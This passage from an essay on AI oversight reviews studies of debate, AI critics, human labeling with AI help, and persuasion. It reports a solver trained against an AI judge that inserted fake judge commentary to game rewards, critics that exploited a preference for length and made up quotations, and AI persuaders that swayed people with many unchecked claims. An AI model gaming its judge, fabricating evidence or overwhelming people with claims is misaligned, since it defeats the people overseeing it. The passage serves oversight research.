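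Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, so the debate was in effect a single critique. In the three successful pairings, the judge with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic alone, so a developer could have obtained labels of about the same quality by asking the critic directly. The reason to keep the judge is that critics may not stay honest once training rewards them for winning.

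### Training with a critic that wants to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the critique and then judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor and the critic's was the remainder, apart from penalties for format and length. The judge stayed fixed throughout training and had no answer key.

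Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained passages made to look like commentary from the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver by checking its answers against a key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the last two. The critic raised the peak by only two points, but accuracy under debate also stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so this stability probably matters more than the two points.

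In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long ones. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, which left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think that critics will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge.

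They also used the answer key to train a critic to persuade the judge of the truth, whichever side it favored. This critic improved slowly. A critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately, so identifying the right answer was evidently easier than convincing this judge of it.

A side result bears directly on preference labels. When the researchers had the judge compare two solutions without a critic, the solver exploited the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. They attribute this to the judge preferring solutions for reasons other than correctness.

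In both studies, an AI model stood in for the human judge. The DeepMind researchers point out that their judge and solver had similar architectures and training data, and that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways. The tasks also had definite answers. Neither study shows that a person would keep checking, as the successful AI judges did.

### People as judges of a debate

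Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims before and after an exchange with GPT-4o models that had access to sources. When two models argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single model argued for one side, chosen at random, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

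When participants started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time. This is the clearest evidence of the danger of a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people across five experiments. The debates concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser didn't help. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

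These gains are real but too small to make the cases checkable. With two options, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a developer who put such labels into the human set would add a lot of error. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related claims the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

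AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Results with AI judges are therefore a poor guide to results with people.

### When the AI is usually right

Both of these studies compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time. Real labelers would more often work with a model that is usually right, which gives them good reason to defer to it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

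In one experiment, 192 people answered questions alone and then again after talking with the model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. Showing some of them arguments for both sides beforehand produced no significant overall gain. In an exploratory analysis, however, these participants were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for correcting a judge.

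Another experiment gave people much more time. Its 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 suggested they look into. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help, so better suggestions might have improved accuracy.

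Doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. For example, an answer about a contract might describe four rules correctly and misapply the fifth. Someone who looks up the first four would find them all correct and trust the model more.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the answers did harm, but their scores give no sign that the answers helped.

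Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. If participants simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's, that would explain much of their success on these questions. This strategy usefully combines two sources of knowledge, but it doesn't make people better at judging the assistant's claims. It will also help less as models come to know nearly everything the participants know. It doesn't explain the gains on the long stories, where the task was quite different.

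### Persuasion and the number of claims

AI assistance could itself introduce errors if AI systems are unusually persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On questions of British policy, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours.

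The advantage seems to come from volume. AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human writing speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters given extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

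This experiment was about opinions rather than labeling, so there was no right answer to find. The AI was instructed to persuade, and nobody argued the other side. The result therefore applies most to a single adviser, the setup in which the other human studies already found problems. In a debate, both sides can produce claims equally fast, so neither might gain an advantage from volume. But one critic defeated its AI judge through sheer length, which suggests that this balance can't be taken for granted. Word limits restored the balance for that judge, and the result with slower AI persuaders gives some reason to try such limits with people.

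### Whether an assisted label is still independent

A human label can correct an AI judge only where the person is right and the judge is wrong. If the assistant tends to err on the same cases as the judge, its help can raise people's overall accuracy while making such corrections rarer.

Suppose an AI judge is wrong on 300 of 1,000 hard pairs of responses. Unaided labelers are right 55% of the time, whether or not the judge is right. They then get help from an AI assistant that favors the better response on 700 pairs. With its help, they are right on 90% of those pairs and 40% of the other 300. In one version, the assistant is the same model as the judge and makes the same errors. In the other, its errors are unrelated to the judge's.

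| | No assistant | Same model as the judge | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs people get right | 550 | 750 | 750 |
| Judge's errors that people would correct | 165 | 120 | 225 |
| Pairs on which people and judge agree | 520 | 810 | 600 |
| Pairs a perfect router gets right | 865 | 820 | 925 |

Both assistants raise the labelers' accuracy by 20 points. But when the assistant is the judge's own model, people catch fewer of the judge's errors than they did without help. They also agree with the judge on 81% of pairs, more than they do without help or with the other assistant, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would choose the arrangement in which people correct the judge least.

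An assistant can have this effect without recommending an answer. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) notes that a detailed AI critique may influence which issues human supervisors attend to. A labeler who checks three alleged flaws and finds them trivial may never look for a fourth that the critic missed and the judge would miss too.

So how independent an assisted label is from the AI depends on what the labeler did. A labeler who runs a line of code that the critic flagged gets the result from the program itself. But if the labeler only reads a persuasive explanation and agrees, the label is little more than a second copy of the AI's opinion. Showing people evidence without a verdict, as in the DeepMind fact-checking study, leaves more of the judgment to them.

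Developers can also record each labeler's verdict before and after assistance, as the human studies here did. They can then measure how often help turns a right answer into a wrong one, but only on cases with known answers. On other cases, they can measure only how often people changed their minds.

### Checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion

Independent checks take several forms. For a unit test, someone writes down an input and the output that a program should produce for it, and a computer runs the program and compares the results. For a formal proof, a model writes each step in a language that a small checking program can verify mechanically, so even a proof too long for anyone to read can be checked. For a forecast, the developer waits and compares it with what happens.

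These checks can give the human set trustworthy labels on hard cases, which it otherwise lacks. In the earlier example, the company's AI judge was right on 65% of the 20,000 hard pairs, but the company could never learn this by collecting more human labels. If independent checks determined the correct label for a random 1,000 of those pairs, the company would know the judge's accuracy on hard pairs to within about 3 percentage points.

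The cases that can be checked usually aren't a random selection. A coding company can test programs but not designs, and what it learns about its judge on programs may not hold for designs. Where a check covers every case, there is little need for an AI judge. The solver that the DeepMind researchers trained against an answer key was the most accurate of the three, though its rewards on familiar problems exceeded its rewards on new ones by a wider margin than with an AI judge.

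People also have to decide what to check. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Tests have similar gaps. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding programs for passing two easy tests produced programs that misled reviewers. Elasky and colleagues found in their debate transcripts that some tests in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, didn't match the written description of the task. The critiques exposed these errors in the supposed ground truth, and a person could confirm them by reading the description next to the test. Outcomes arrive late, and one good result may be luck, so judging a forecaster or a planner by outcomes takes many cases.

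### Where the credit belongs

If a critic's help made labelers reliably right on cases that used to be too hard for them, the three-way test would compare the hybrid with unlimited labels from the same people with the same help. Those labels would cover the harder cases too. An AI judge that learned from 10,000 of them and labeled a million more would be spreading an improvement that came from the critic. By this test, assistance extends oversight, and hybrid labeling makes it affordable to apply that extension to more cases.

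An AI judge could save a lot of money. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 for each question that a freelancer researched. At that rate, 10,000 labels would cost $175,000 and a million would cost $17.5 million. Few developers would pay $17.5 million, so without an AI judge most hard cases would never get a carefully assisted label.

The other view is that assistance and hybrid labeling form one system and deserve joint credit, and not only because they save money. Assisted labels can train a better AI judge, which can then serve as a better critic and help people label still harder cases. Leike's proposal to train assistants on successively harder tasks has this structure. If each round depends on the one before, removing either the critic or the judge would stop the process, so it makes little sense to ask which one extended oversight.

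That is a good argument if the loop runs as described. But a blind spot in the judge could carry over to the next critic, giving people less chance of finding it with each round. To find out which happens, researchers would need to have people label hard cases with known answers, train a judge on those labels, and have the same people label the cases again with that judge as critic. They could then check whether people now get right what they got wrong before. A parallel group that kept the original critic would show how much the hybrid labels had contributed. The debate studies with AI judges had no human labelers, and those with human judges trained no reward model on the verdicts, so none of them completed a full round.
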